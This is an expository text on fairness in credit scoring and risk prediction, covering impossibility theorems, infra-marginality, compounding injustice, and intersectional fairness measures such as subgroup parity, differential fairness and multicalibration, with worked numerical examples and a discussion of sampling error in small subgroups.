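In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the same identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer replied that people with high-risk scores reoffended about equally often in both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally precise for both groups had to have different error rates.

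*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for predicted probabilities, without relying on a cut-off. Applied to credit, the first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay, in every group. The other two conditions are that people who repay have the same average predicted probability in every group, and that people who default do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups repay equally often or the model predicts perfectly.

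If the model treats both groups alike, people who repay have the same average score x in each group, and people who default have the same average score y. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its repayment rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). When the groups have different repayment rates, this equation can hold for both only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction.

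Combining attributes makes the conflict harder to avoid, because every subgroup would have to repay at the same rate to avoid it. Spanish borrowers under 25 repaid only about one percentage point less often than older ones, so a test on age alone involves almost no conflict. For young parents, the difference is about 13 points.

### Error rates and the test at the cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates will usually differ between groups even if a lender holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose every applicant has either a 90% or a 50% chance of repaying, the model estimates these chances correctly, and the lender approves anyone above 80%.

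| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance, all approved | 700 | 500 |
| Applicants with a 50% chance, all refused | 300 | 500 |
| Repayment rate | 78% | 70% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 81% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 17% |

Two people with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision, yet the average odds difference is −0.16, a wider gap than any in the Spanish study. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, but whether the lender applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the cut-off.

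Requiring equal error rates can even reward worse predictions. By discarding information about Black defendants in the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the shares of Black and white non-reoffenders wrongly classed as high risk. But they had to discard so much that the score ranked Black defendants by risk barely better than chance.

Average repayment among approved borrowers can mislead too. Suppose most approved applicants in one group have a 95% chance of repaying and most in another have an 82% chance. Comparing the groups' repayment rates would suggest that the lender was stricter with the first group, even if it required at least an 80% chance from everyone. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses a lending example to explain this error. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows that it also occurs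 in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

An alternative, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination, is to compare applicants just above the cut-off. If young parents who barely qualify repay more often than others who barely qualify, the lender is holding young parents to a stricter standard. If they repay equally often, it is applying the same standard.

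It is hard to identify who barely qualified. Blattner and Nelson looked at marginal borrowers whom banks approved just before Community Reinvestment Act examinations. They found that 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, which gives no clear evidence of different standards.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used the nearly random assignment of applicants to loan examiners at a British lender. Applicants whom only the more lenient examiners would approve are close to the cut-off. The decisions were biased against immigrant and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, but not when judged by the short-run measure that the lender used to evaluate its examiners. The result of a bias test can therefore depend on which outcome it uses. They also found that a decision rule based on machine learning predictions of long-run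 profit could increase profits and eliminate the bias.

Even a lender that passes this test may be treating people unfairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from postcodes alone. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, those at the cut-off will repay equally often too. But the bank will refuse creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas whom it could have identified from their income and credit history. Noisy scores can have the same effect even when the lender doesn't intend to discriminate.

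Kim and colleagues did not compare borrowers at the cut-off, so the study's error rates cannot show whether the model was harsher on young parents than on others with the same chance of repaying.

### Good payers who look risky

One reply to the repayment objection is that lenders refuse creditworthy members of a subgroup because other people in it default. In the example above, the lender refuses 36% of the applicants in group B who would have repaid, compared with 19% in group A.

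American credit scores show the same conflict. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell behind on payments in the next four years. By this comparison, the scores are too favourable to Black borrowers. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records both before and afterwards, Black consumers' scores were on average more than 30 points lower than white consumers' scores.

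Race and class also combine in these scores. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th.

A defender of the single cut-off can answer that all imperfect predictions have this effect. The lender also refuses 150 good payers in group A, whose chance of repaying looked no better than that of the 250 in group B. It is unclear why only group B should get an easier standard.

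The reply is stronger if the lender could tell good payers from bad ones at a reasonable cost. With better information, it could approve many of the 250 without accepting more defaults. The lender would then be refusing them because of the data it chose to use as well as the group's repayment rate.

### What a repayment record measures

Repayment also depends on the terms of the loan. If a lender charges young parents higher interest or gives them less time to repay, the larger instalments may cause some of the defaults that seem to justify those terms. Past exclusion can also make repayment harder, for instance if people whom banks refuse turn to more expensive lenders and have less money left for later debts.

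Much of the damage to young people's credit records comes from unpaid bills rather than earlier loans. Bakker and colleagues found that the most common serious delinquencies in young adulthood were on phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. Missed payments on credit cards, car loans, student loans and mortgages were much less common.

In the same study, disadvantaged groups later fell behind on payments more often than other borrowers with the same credit score, which weakens the claim that scores exaggerate differences between groups. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35% of the gaps in delinquency by race, parental income and hometown. Childhood surroundings seem to matter more, at least for the hometown gaps. Bakker and colleagues compared people whose families had moved when they were at different ages, and estimated that childhood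 surroundings account for more than half of those gaps. People don't choose where they grow up, so a real difference in repayment can still be undeserved.

### Does acting on past injustice make it worse?

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, for example when biased managers underrate women's work. It can also create real differences in income or health that the data record accurately, so more accurate data would solve only the first problem.

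Hellman argues that there is a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A lender compounds an injustice if it makes the victim worse off by basing a decision on the injustice or its immediate effects. In one of Hellman's examples, Darnell has a low salary because employers discriminated against him. A lender that refuses him a mortgage because of his salary adds to the harm. Using his credit history, health or marital status instead may not avoid the problem, because discrimination could have affected those too.

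The claim is modest, because other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman accepts that it may change decisions only for people who just miss the cut-off. Hellman also notes that an insurer that did not charge victims of domestic abuse higher premiums could lose customers to its rivals, so a law covering all insurers might be necessary. Lenders could face the same competitive pressure.

For young parents, the argument depends on why they repay less often. It applies if employers discriminate against young mothers or if unjustly poor schooling led to low pay. If the cause is illness or the ordinary cost of raising a child, the parents have suffered misfortune rather than injustice, and Hellman leaves open whether misfortune should count. The lender does not need proof that injustice was the cause, but the reason to approve the loan gets weaker as injustice becomes less likely.

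Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. Many people think it is bad to burden someone who is already badly off through no fault of their own, whatever the cause. Eidelson thinks this concern explains much of the appeal of Hellman's examples. But this concern does not necessarily favour easier selection standards. Eidelson points out that an employer might do more good by instead spending the money on the very worst off, who rarely come close to qualifying for the job.

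Eidelson's own objection is to the effects on society. When disadvantage follows race or gender, it reinforces stereotypes and concentrates hardship in the same social networks, which then offer fewer opportunities. Choosing people by accurate predictions can preserve that pattern.

This argument is harder to apply to some subgroups. Single mothers may face a recognisable stigma, but few people think of young married borrowers as a social group. Hellman's principle can protect members of any subgroup, provided an injustice contributed to their low repayment.

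### Loans that people cannot repay

Approving a loan can harm a borrower who then defaults. Nearly half of the young parents in the Spanish data defaulted on loans that the lender had approved. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and worse access to credit later, and that the wider harms fall mostly on their own communities. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria to help disadvantaged applicants, many of whom then go through foreclosure or bankruptcy. If this increases inequality overall, Eidelson's argument supports keeping the original criteria, even though they exclude more people from the disadvantaged group.

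In the earlier example, the lender would have to approve about 231 more people in group B, each with a 50% chance of repaying, to raise the group's true positive rate to group A's. With the same profits and losses per loan as before, the lender would lose about €35,000 on these loans.

Whether these borrowers would benefit from a loan depends on how much they gain by repaying it and lose by defaulting. If a loan is worth €200 to someone who repays it and default costs them €200, it is worth taking whenever the chance of repaying is above 50%. An 80% cut-off then excludes many people who would gain. If default costs them €800, the loan is worth taking only above 80%, and the same cut-off suits both borrowers and the lender. Some people might do better with a smaller loan or lower instalments than with either a full loan or a refusal, but the usual fairness measures count only approvals and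 refusals.

### What happens when lenders ignore an attribute

Ignoring a sensitive attribute can also disadvantage people. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) analysed 9,707 loans from a Lithuanian platform that connects borrowers with individual investors. European Union rules prevent the platform from setting prices by gender. The odds of default were 37% higher for men than for women with the same credit rating, age, education and other recorded characteristics. Given the overall default rate of 7.9%, this implies that roughly 9% of men and 7% of women with similar profiles defaulted.

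The study found no significant gender difference in interest rates after the same adjustments, and average rates were nearly identical for men and women in every age group. On average, women therefore seem to have paid too much for their risk and men too little. The researchers call this an implicit cross-subsidy but do not calculate its size. The gap in default rates was wider among older borrowers, so older women may have overpaid the most.

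The platform's data do not show whether borrowers had children or a partner with an income, so some of the apparent effect of gender may reflect differences in households. If so, pricing by gender would still overcharge some people, such as men whose households made them low risks.

A larger American audit found a similar error for women and the opposite one for Black borrowers. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. They compared returns because a lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from every group. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%.

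The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this could not explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups. Coots and colleagues built their own model from the platform's data, leaving out race and gender. The model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. These errors probably partly offset each other for Black women, so correcting for only one attribute could make their prices less accurate.

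Including race and gender corrected the model's errors for each group but barely improved its overall accuracy. Approval rates would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black borrowers. Race and gender had to be inferred from names and other data, and the audit tested the pricing of loans the platform had made, not its refusals.

Ignoring parenthood would raise the estimates for young parents, the opposite of what ignoring gender did to those for Lithuanian women. If the Spanish lender had given everyone under 25 the same repayment estimate, it would have been about 64%. That is 12 points too high for young parents but, because they are such a small subgroup, only 1 point too low for young people without children. The greater danger would be to young parents, more of whom would get loans they could not repay.

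### Evidence that could settle the factual disputes

A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and compare their repayment across subgroups. If young parents in the sample repaid more often than others, the lender would have been holding them to a stricter standard, and if they repaid less often, a more lenient one. The sample would also give the lender repayment data on applicants it would normally reject.

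Equal repayment rates at the cut-off would not show whether the lender could have identified more of the applicants who would repay. To find out, the lender could collect more information about applicants with little credit history and test whether its model then approves more young parents who would repay without approving more who would default.

Randomly varying loan terms would help separate the borrower's risk from the loan's effect on repayment. If lower instalments narrowed the repayment gap, the original terms would be part of its cause. Following approved and rejected marginal applicants for several years would show whether approval left them better off or deeper in debt.

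These studies cannot show whether lenders owe more to victims of injustice than to people who have simply been unlucky, or how much profit lenders should give up to help either group.

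## How is fairness across combinations defined mathematically?

A measure of fairness across many subgroups has to combine many gaps into one number. Most measures are based on the worst-treated subgroup, but they score its gap very differently. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the lender approves 45% of the 100 young parents and 65% of everyone else, or 64.8% overall. Two established measures score this case close to zero, while two others show a serious disparity.

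### Gaps weighted by group size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's approval gap by its share of all applicants. Their criterion, subgroup parity, sets a limit γ on this product for every subgroup g in a chosen family:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

For the young parents, the score is 0.01 × |0.648 − 0.45|, or 0.00198. Multiplying it by the 10,000 applicants gives 19.8, the number of extra approvals that would bring young parents up to the overall rate. The measure reflects how many people a disparity affects.

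Kearns and colleagues also define a version for error rates, where the weight is the share of all applicants who both belong to the subgroup and have the relevant outcome. Suppose 60 of the young parents would repay, and the lender approves half of them but 80% of all applicants who would repay. The weight is 0.006 and the gap in approval rates is 0.3, so the score is 0.006 × 0.3, or 0.0018.

An auditor using subgroup parity has to check large groups as well as small ones. Suppose sex, age and parenthood divide applicants into eight equal subgroups, and the lender approves 55% of every subgroup of women and 65% of every subgroup of men. Each subgroup scores 0.125 × 0.05, or about 0.006, which is within a limit of 0.01. But women as a whole score 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, which exceeds the limit.

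Maximum subgroup discrepancy, which Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, introduced, compares the people the lender approved with the people it refused. It is the largest difference between a subgroup's shares of the two:

max over g of |P(g | Ŷ = 1) − P(g | Ŷ = 0)|

Young parents make up 45 of the 6,480 approved applicants (0.7%) and 55 of the 3,520 refused applicants (1.6%), a difference of about 0.9 percentage points. The same formula can compare any two data sets. For example, a lender could use it to find the subgroup whose share of past loans differs most from its share of the population.

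In 2026, Němeček and colleagues proved that subgroup parity and maximum subgroup discrepancy always pick out the same worst subgroup. Let q be the overall approval rate, a the share of all applicants who are in subgroup g and approved, and r the share who are in g and refused. The difference between the subgroup's shares of approved and refused applicants is:

a/q − r/(1 − q) = [a − q(a + r)] / [q(1 − q)]

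Since a + r is P(g) and a is P(g) × P(Ŷ = 1 | g), the numerator equals P(g) × [P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − q]. Its absolute value is the subgroup parity score. The divisor q(1 − q) is the same for every subgroup, so both measures rank subgroups in the same order. For the young parents, 0.00198 / (0.648 × 0.352) gives 0.009, as before.

The two measures still need different limits. The divisor is never more than 0.25, so the discrepancy is at least four times the subgroup parity score. For a mortgage lender that refuses only 3.7% of applicants, the discrepancy is 28 times the score.

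### Ratios between subgroups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, leave group size out and compare subgroups in pairs. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome y and any two subgroups s and t:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio, and it is zero if all subgroups have the same rates. Refusals count as well as approvals. In the example, the approval rates give ln(0.65/0.45), or 0.37, and the refusal rates give ln(0.55/0.35), or 0.45, so ε is 0.45. A four-fifths ratio corresponds to an ε of 0.22, so the disparity is well beyond that threshold.

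Unlike subgroup parity, differential fairness automatically covers the larger groups, because their rates are averages of their subgroups' rates. In the example, ε is only 0.06 for age alone and 0.01 for parenthood alone.

Differential fairness does not adjust for differences in repayment. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in measured risk often result from unfair conditions in society. For people who do not accept that argument, they offer a second measure, bias amplification, which subtracts the ε of the recorded outcomes from the ε of the model's decisions. Suppose 52% of the young parents and 65% of everyone else would repay, roughly as in the Spanish data. The outcomes then have an ε of ln(0.48/0.35), or 0.32, and the model's bias amplification is 0.14.

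Another variant compares subgroups only within categories that might justify a difference, such as loan size. A limit that holds in every category does not always hold overall, although Foulds and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a lender approves 80% of small loans and 40% of large ones, regardless of who applies. If three-quarters of young parents and one-quarter of other applicants want large loans, the lender approves 50% of young parents and 70% of the others, even though both groups have the same approval rate for each loan size.

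A simpler measure divides the lowest subgroup rate by the highest. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes applying this worst-to-best ratio to any existing fairness measure, including approval rates and true positive rates. In the example, the ratio for approval rates is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

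The scores differ so much because only two of the measures depend on the subgroup's size. The table shows what happens if young parents make up 10% of applicants instead of 1%, with the same approval rates:

| Measure | Young parents are 1% | Young parents are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup parity | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
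| Worst-to-best ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A young parent has a 45% chance of approval in both columns. The ratios measure that parent's disadvantage, while the weighted measures also depend on how many people share it.

### Should small groups count for less?

Kearns and colleagues weight gaps by group size because rates in tiny groups vary so much by chance that the largest gap in a long list may well belong to a handful of people. A lender that approved everyone with the same 65% probability would refuse all members of a four-person group 1.5% of the time. Among 200 such groups, about three would have no approvals and an apparent gap of 65 points. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, the weighting reduces that gap to 0.0004 × 0.65, or about 0.0003, well below the score for the young parents.

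With weighting, a large enough data set gives accurate estimates for every subgroup at once, provided the family of subgroups is not too complex. Without weighting, each subgroup needs enough members of its own. Němeček and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for maximum subgroup discrepancy. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups.

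However, these guarantees are of little use for very small subgroups. With two yes-or-no attributes and the example's 3,520 refusals, the true discrepancy could exceed the measured 0.009 by up to 0.14 at 95% confidence, according to the formula of Němeček and colleagues. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are much smaller, but lowering the bound to 0.009 would require more than 800,000 refusals.

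The main objection to weighting by group size is that it lowers the standard for minorities. Foulds and colleagues imagine a model that gives a good outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the model's subgroup parity score for that group is 0.175, where lower is fairer. If the minority is 1% of the population, the score falls to 0.007, although still only 10% of its members get a good outcome.

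Under subgroup parity, a group one-tenth the size of another may have a gap ten times as large. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. A group whose share of applicants is below the limit γ has essentially no protection. With γ at 0.01, the lender in the example could refuse all 100 young parents and still pass with a score of 0.006. Němeček and colleagues used that limit in most of their experiments, although they applied it to false positive rates.

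Chance variation in a group's approval rate depends on how many people are in the group, but the weight depends on the group's share of all applicants. If the lender had a million applicants with the same rates, it would have 10,000 young parents and could measure their approval rate to within about one percentage point. Chance variation would then no longer be a reason to discount their gap, but the score would still be 0.002.

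Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that weighting discourages lenders from collecting data on small groups. Suppose the lender adds 900 young parents to its records and approves 45% of them too. Young parents are now 9% of applicants, and their score rises from 0.002 to 0.017, though the lender treats them the same as before.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested this effect on standard data sets, using prediction accuracy instead of approval rates. They trained models on growing samples and tracked the weighted gap for groups that made up at most 10% of the data. When they added data only for the small group, its weighted gap rose consistently in two of the four data sets they describe in detail, and for most small groups in the other two. When they added data for everyone, the weighted gaps stayed about the same in one data set and tended to fall in the other three. The perverse incentive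 therefore applies only to data collection aimed at a particular small group. An auditor could remove it by using fixed population shares as weights, but the standard would still be weaker for small groups.

### Differences or ratios

The choice between differences and ratios is separate from the choice to weight by size. An auditor could use the unweighted 20-point difference between young parents and everyone else. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the weight from subgroup parity would meet their objection but remove its statistical guarantee.

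Ratios give different results depending on whether they compare approvals or refusals. In the mortgage study by Horowitz and colleagues, the adjusted refusal rate was 2.3% for two white applicants and 6.1% for a Black applicant alone. The difference is 3.8 percentage points, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the refusal rate is 2.7 times as high, which gives an ε of 0.98. This is more than twice the young parents' ε, although the disparity affects about 4 applicants in 100 instead of 20.

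Differential fairness is very sensitive to differences in refusal rates when a lender approves almost everyone. This is useful if a refusal is damaging. A difference in approval rates is easier to interpret than a ratio if the question is how many more people would have received loans under equal treatment.

Ratios also cannot be used reliably when a rate is zero. If a subgroup has three applicants and the lender refuses them all, ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the count of each outcome. For example, adding one approval and one refusal would raise the estimated approval rate from zero to one in five. Němeček and colleagues note that the result depends mainly on the constant when there are many attributes and few people in each subgroup.

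### Equality at a lower level

The lender in the example could get a perfect score on all four measures by lowering everyone else's approval rate to 45%. It would refuse 1,980 more people without approving any more young parents. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and traces it to strict egalitarianism, the view that only the comparison between groups matters.

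*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two models. The true positive rates for the worst-off and best-off subgroups are 50% and 60% in the first model, and 65% and 95% in the second. The first model is fairer by the measure of differential fairness for true positive rates, with an ε of 0.18 against 0.38, although both subgroups do better under the second. With many subgroups, most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off one, so levelling down, or narrowing the gap by making subgroups worse off, may hardly affect overall performance and can go unnoticed.

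Worst-group error avoids this problem. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, define it as the highest average loss in any subgroup:

max over g of E[loss | g]

The loss can be any measure of error. If it is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, the worst-group error is 50% for the first model and 35% for the second, so the second is better. The score depends only on the worst-off subgroup, so a lender cannot improve it by harming the others. But it does not reflect inequality between subgroups. If the model approved 65% of creditworthy applicants in the worst-off subgroup, the score would be the same whether it approved 66% or 95% in the best-off. A subgroup whose outcomes are hard to predict may also have the highest error under every available model.

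Maheshwari and colleagues propose measuring unfairness as a weighted average of the worst-off subgroup's error and the relative gap between subgroups. Their printed formula for the gap divides the best-off subgroup's error by the worst-off subgroup's, which wrongly gives equal subgroups the highest unfairness score. Subtracting that ratio from 1 fixes the problem and reproduces the result they report for their example, which compares two models. With this correction, the second model, which is better for both subgroups, scores as fairer only if the worst-off subgroup's error gets more than 81% of the weight. They recommend 75% when the priority is to help disadvantaged groups, and at that weight the first model would still score as fairer.

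### Multicalibration

The measures so far concern decisions or errors in decisions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, instead ask whether predicted probabilities are accurate. They describe a lender that puts its effort into predicting repayment outside a disadvantaged community but gives everyone inside it the same low probability. That probability may match the community's average repayment rate, but the lender refuses all the members who were likely to repay.

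A model is calibrated for a group S if, for each predicted probability v, the share of people in S with that prediction who repay is within a tolerance α of v:

|P(Y = 1 | S, prediction = v) − v| ≤ α

The formal definition uses people's true chances of repaying and allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group. Multicalibration requires this for every group in a large family, in which groups may overlap. Suppose a model gives 2,800 applicants a 75% chance of repaying:

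| | Applicants | Would repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, no children | 900 | 690 | 77% |
| 25 or over, with children | 900 | 660 | 73% |
| Under 25, no children | 900 | 660 | 73% |
| Under 25, with children | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The prediction is exactly right for each age group and for people with and without children. For example, 750 of the 1,000 applicants under 25 would repay, as predicted. But the prediction is 15 points too low for young parents, so a lender with an 80% cut-off refuses all 100 of them, including the 90 who would repay. The lender also gives up €5,000, assuming the same profits and losses per loan as before. Multicalibration with a tolerance of two points would require a prediction between 88% and 92% for this group, which is high enough for approval.

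The same rule can lower a subgroup's approval rate. If only 52 of the 100 young parents would repay, their prediction would have to be close to 52%. Multicalibration protects people from a lender that misjudges their subgroup, but it does not shield them from the consequences of a real difference in repayment. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose calibration over equal error rates partly because the two generally conflict. They acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct unfair data, such as salaries that past discrimination has lowered. It also does not help if the lender's data cannot identify the people who would repay. Foulds and colleagues consider it weaker than differential fairness from a civil rights perspective, because it concerns the reliability of predictions rather than who gets the loans.

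The original definition applies the same tolerance to small and large groups but excludes groups below a minimum share of the population. Halving that minimum would nearly triple the paper's estimate of the number of past loans needed, and halving the tolerance would multiply the estimate by about 45.

Gohar and Cheng give a different formula, which in effect multiplies the error by the group's share of the people with that prediction. In the example, this reduces the young parents' error from 0.15 to 0.005. Their version has the same weakness for small groups as subgroup parity, so a lender that claims multicalibration needs to specify which version it used.

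A looser requirement, multiaccuracy, is only that each group's average prediction be correct. Suppose every young parent has an 85% chance of repaying, but a model gives half of them 75% and the other half 95%. The average is correct, so the model passes, even though a lender with an 80% cut-off would refuse half of them when it should approve them all.

### Which groups count

Each measure also needs a family of groups to check. The simplest family is conjunctions, which join attributes with "and", such as "under 25 and a parent". Each yes-or-no attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so ten such attributes give about 59,000 groups. One of the census data sets that Němeček and colleagues used has 12 attributes, some with many values, which give more than 56 million possible conjunctions.

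Kearns and colleagues tested a broader family of groups, defined by linear threshold functions. Such a function gives each attribute a number of points and includes everyone whose total reaches a threshold. If being young, being a parent and being single each earn one point, a threshold of two picks out everyone with at least two of these characteristics, a group that no single conjunction can define.

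Suppose the three characteristics divide applicants into eight equal subgroups, and the lender approves 50% of people with at least two of the characteristics and 70% of the rest. The overall rate is 60%. The subgroup parity score for that first group is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The highest score for any conjunction is 0.025. If the limit were 0.03, an auditor who checked only conjunctions would pass this lender.

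With yes-or-no attributes, a points rule can describe any conjunction, so a limit that holds for all points rules also holds for all conjunctions. Němeček and colleagues nevertheless prefer conjunctions, because each one identifies a recognisable subgroup and makes a remedy easier to design. Limiting only conjunctions also restricts the model less, which leaves more room for accurate predictions. But age and other continuous attributes have to be divided into bands, so the result may depend on, for example, whether the age cut-off is 25 or 30.

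Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let groups depend on any of the applicant's data, not just sensitive attributes. For example, one group could be people with a new bank account who pay nursery fees and the whole rent alone. This can protect people whose age or family status the lender never recorded, but only if the available data reveal enough about them.

Gohar and Cheng, citing work by Youjin Kong, warn that choosing which groups to protect based on how efficiently an algorithm can find them risks repeating the gerrymandering that fairness measures should prevent. They recommend involving more of the affected people in the choice.

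## Which combinations should be tested, and how small can a group be?

Each yes-or-no attribute added to an audit doubles the number of subgroups, so n attributes give 2^n subgroups. Ten attributes give 1,024, and seventeen give 131,072, more than the number of borrowers in the Spanish data.

The number of subgroups grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a fairly modest European list of three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. Even without age, these give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. If the 38,837 loans in the Spanish test set were spread evenly over them, each subgroup would have about 15 loans. Real populations are uneven, so many subgroups would have far fewer.

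An audit that also covers broader groups, defined by only some of the attributes, has even more groups to check. In *humancompatible.detect*, Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) count up to 5,772,124,799 for US census data. Software can search that many groups, but this doesn't help when a group has too few people in the data.

### Sampling error in the Spanish subgroups

Averaging over 500 resamples, as Kim and colleagues did, does not make a small subgroup's result more reliable, because every resample draws on the same few borrowers. They published no margins of error, but their counts allow a rough estimate of the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves a result. The estimates below are not the study's own. They assume that the model approves 80% of a subgroup's members who would repay (a true positive rate of 0.8) and 50% of those who would default (a false positive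 rate of 0.5). With R members who repaid and D who defaulted in the test set, the standard error of the average odds difference is about:

½ √(0.8 × 0.2 / R + 0.5 × 0.5 / D)

The comparison group adds similar terms, but they hardly matter because that group is much larger. Of the 36 young borrowers with three or more children, 16 repaid and 20 defaulted. The test set would contain about five who repaid and six who defaulted, which gives a standard error of 0.14. A different decision about one of the five who repaid would change the average odds difference by 10 percentage points.

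The table applies the formula to the six comparisons that failed the study's test and to young divorced borrowers, who narrowly passed. The last column shows a range of about two standard errors on either side of the reported gap.

| Groups compared | Among | Disadvantaged subgroup in test set | Reported gap | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 and older | Married | 175 | −0.151 | 0.03 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
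| Three or more children and none | Under 25 | 11 | −0.144 | 0.14 | −0.41 to 0.13 |
| One or two children and none | Under 25 | 429 | −0.140 | 0.02 | −0.19 to −0.09 |
| Three or more children and none | Single | 251 | −0.123 | 0.03 | −0.18 to −0.06 |
| Under 25 and older | One or two children | 429 | −0.121 | 0.02 | −0.16 to −0.08 |
| Single parents and everyone else | Under 25 | 350 | −0.121 | 0.03 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
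| Under 25 and older | Divorced | 35 | −0.099 | 0.08 | −0.25 to 0.06 |

The result for young borrowers with three or more children is no larger than its standard error, so it is consistent with no gap. The other five failures are at least four standard errors from zero, much further than chance would plausibly produce. But all seven ranges include −0.10, the study's limit. There is therefore strong evidence that young parents and young married borrowers fared worse, but much weaker evidence that any one of these gaps exceeds 10 points.

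Replacing the assumed rates with the model's overall rates, estimated earlier at 0.86 and 0.59, would lower the largest standard error only from 0.14 to 0.13. A more serious problem is that the formula treats the model as fixed, when a model fitted to a different sample of past loans might have produced different gaps.

The same formula gives the minimum size of a subgroup. If half the subgroup's members repay, a lender needs about 160 members in the test set for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. To detect a gap of 5 points, it needs four times as many.

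### A test that adapts to the size of the group

A fixed limit on the gap between groups, such as 10 points, treats a subgroup of 11 people the same as one of 11,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could explain the gap, and they use a different method for small subgroups.

The auditor first counts the approvals and refusals inside the subgroup and outside it. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the lender approves 45 young parents and refuses 55, and it approves 6,435 other applicants and refuses 3,465. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap in approval rates by its standard error. The gap is −20 points and the standard error is 5 points, which gives −4. At the usual 5% significance level, a result beyond about 2 in either direction counts as a violation.

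The Wald test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate in small samples, so if any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. The Bayesian test starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible set of approval rates as equally likely, and updates it with the four counts. A computer draws many sets of approval rates from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. If the middle 95% of these gaps does not include zero, the result counts as a violation.

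If only ten young parents applied and the lender refused six of them, compared with 35% of everyone else, the middle 95% of the gaps would run from about −48 to +4 points, so the test would not report a violation. It would report one if the lender refused seven of the ten.

If a subgroup is too small, a test cannot show that it is disadvantaged, even if the lender refuses every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for a test to show a disadvantage. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the sizes below such a limit a "no-power zone". Finding no violation for a subgroup in this zone gives the lender no information about how it treats that subgroup.

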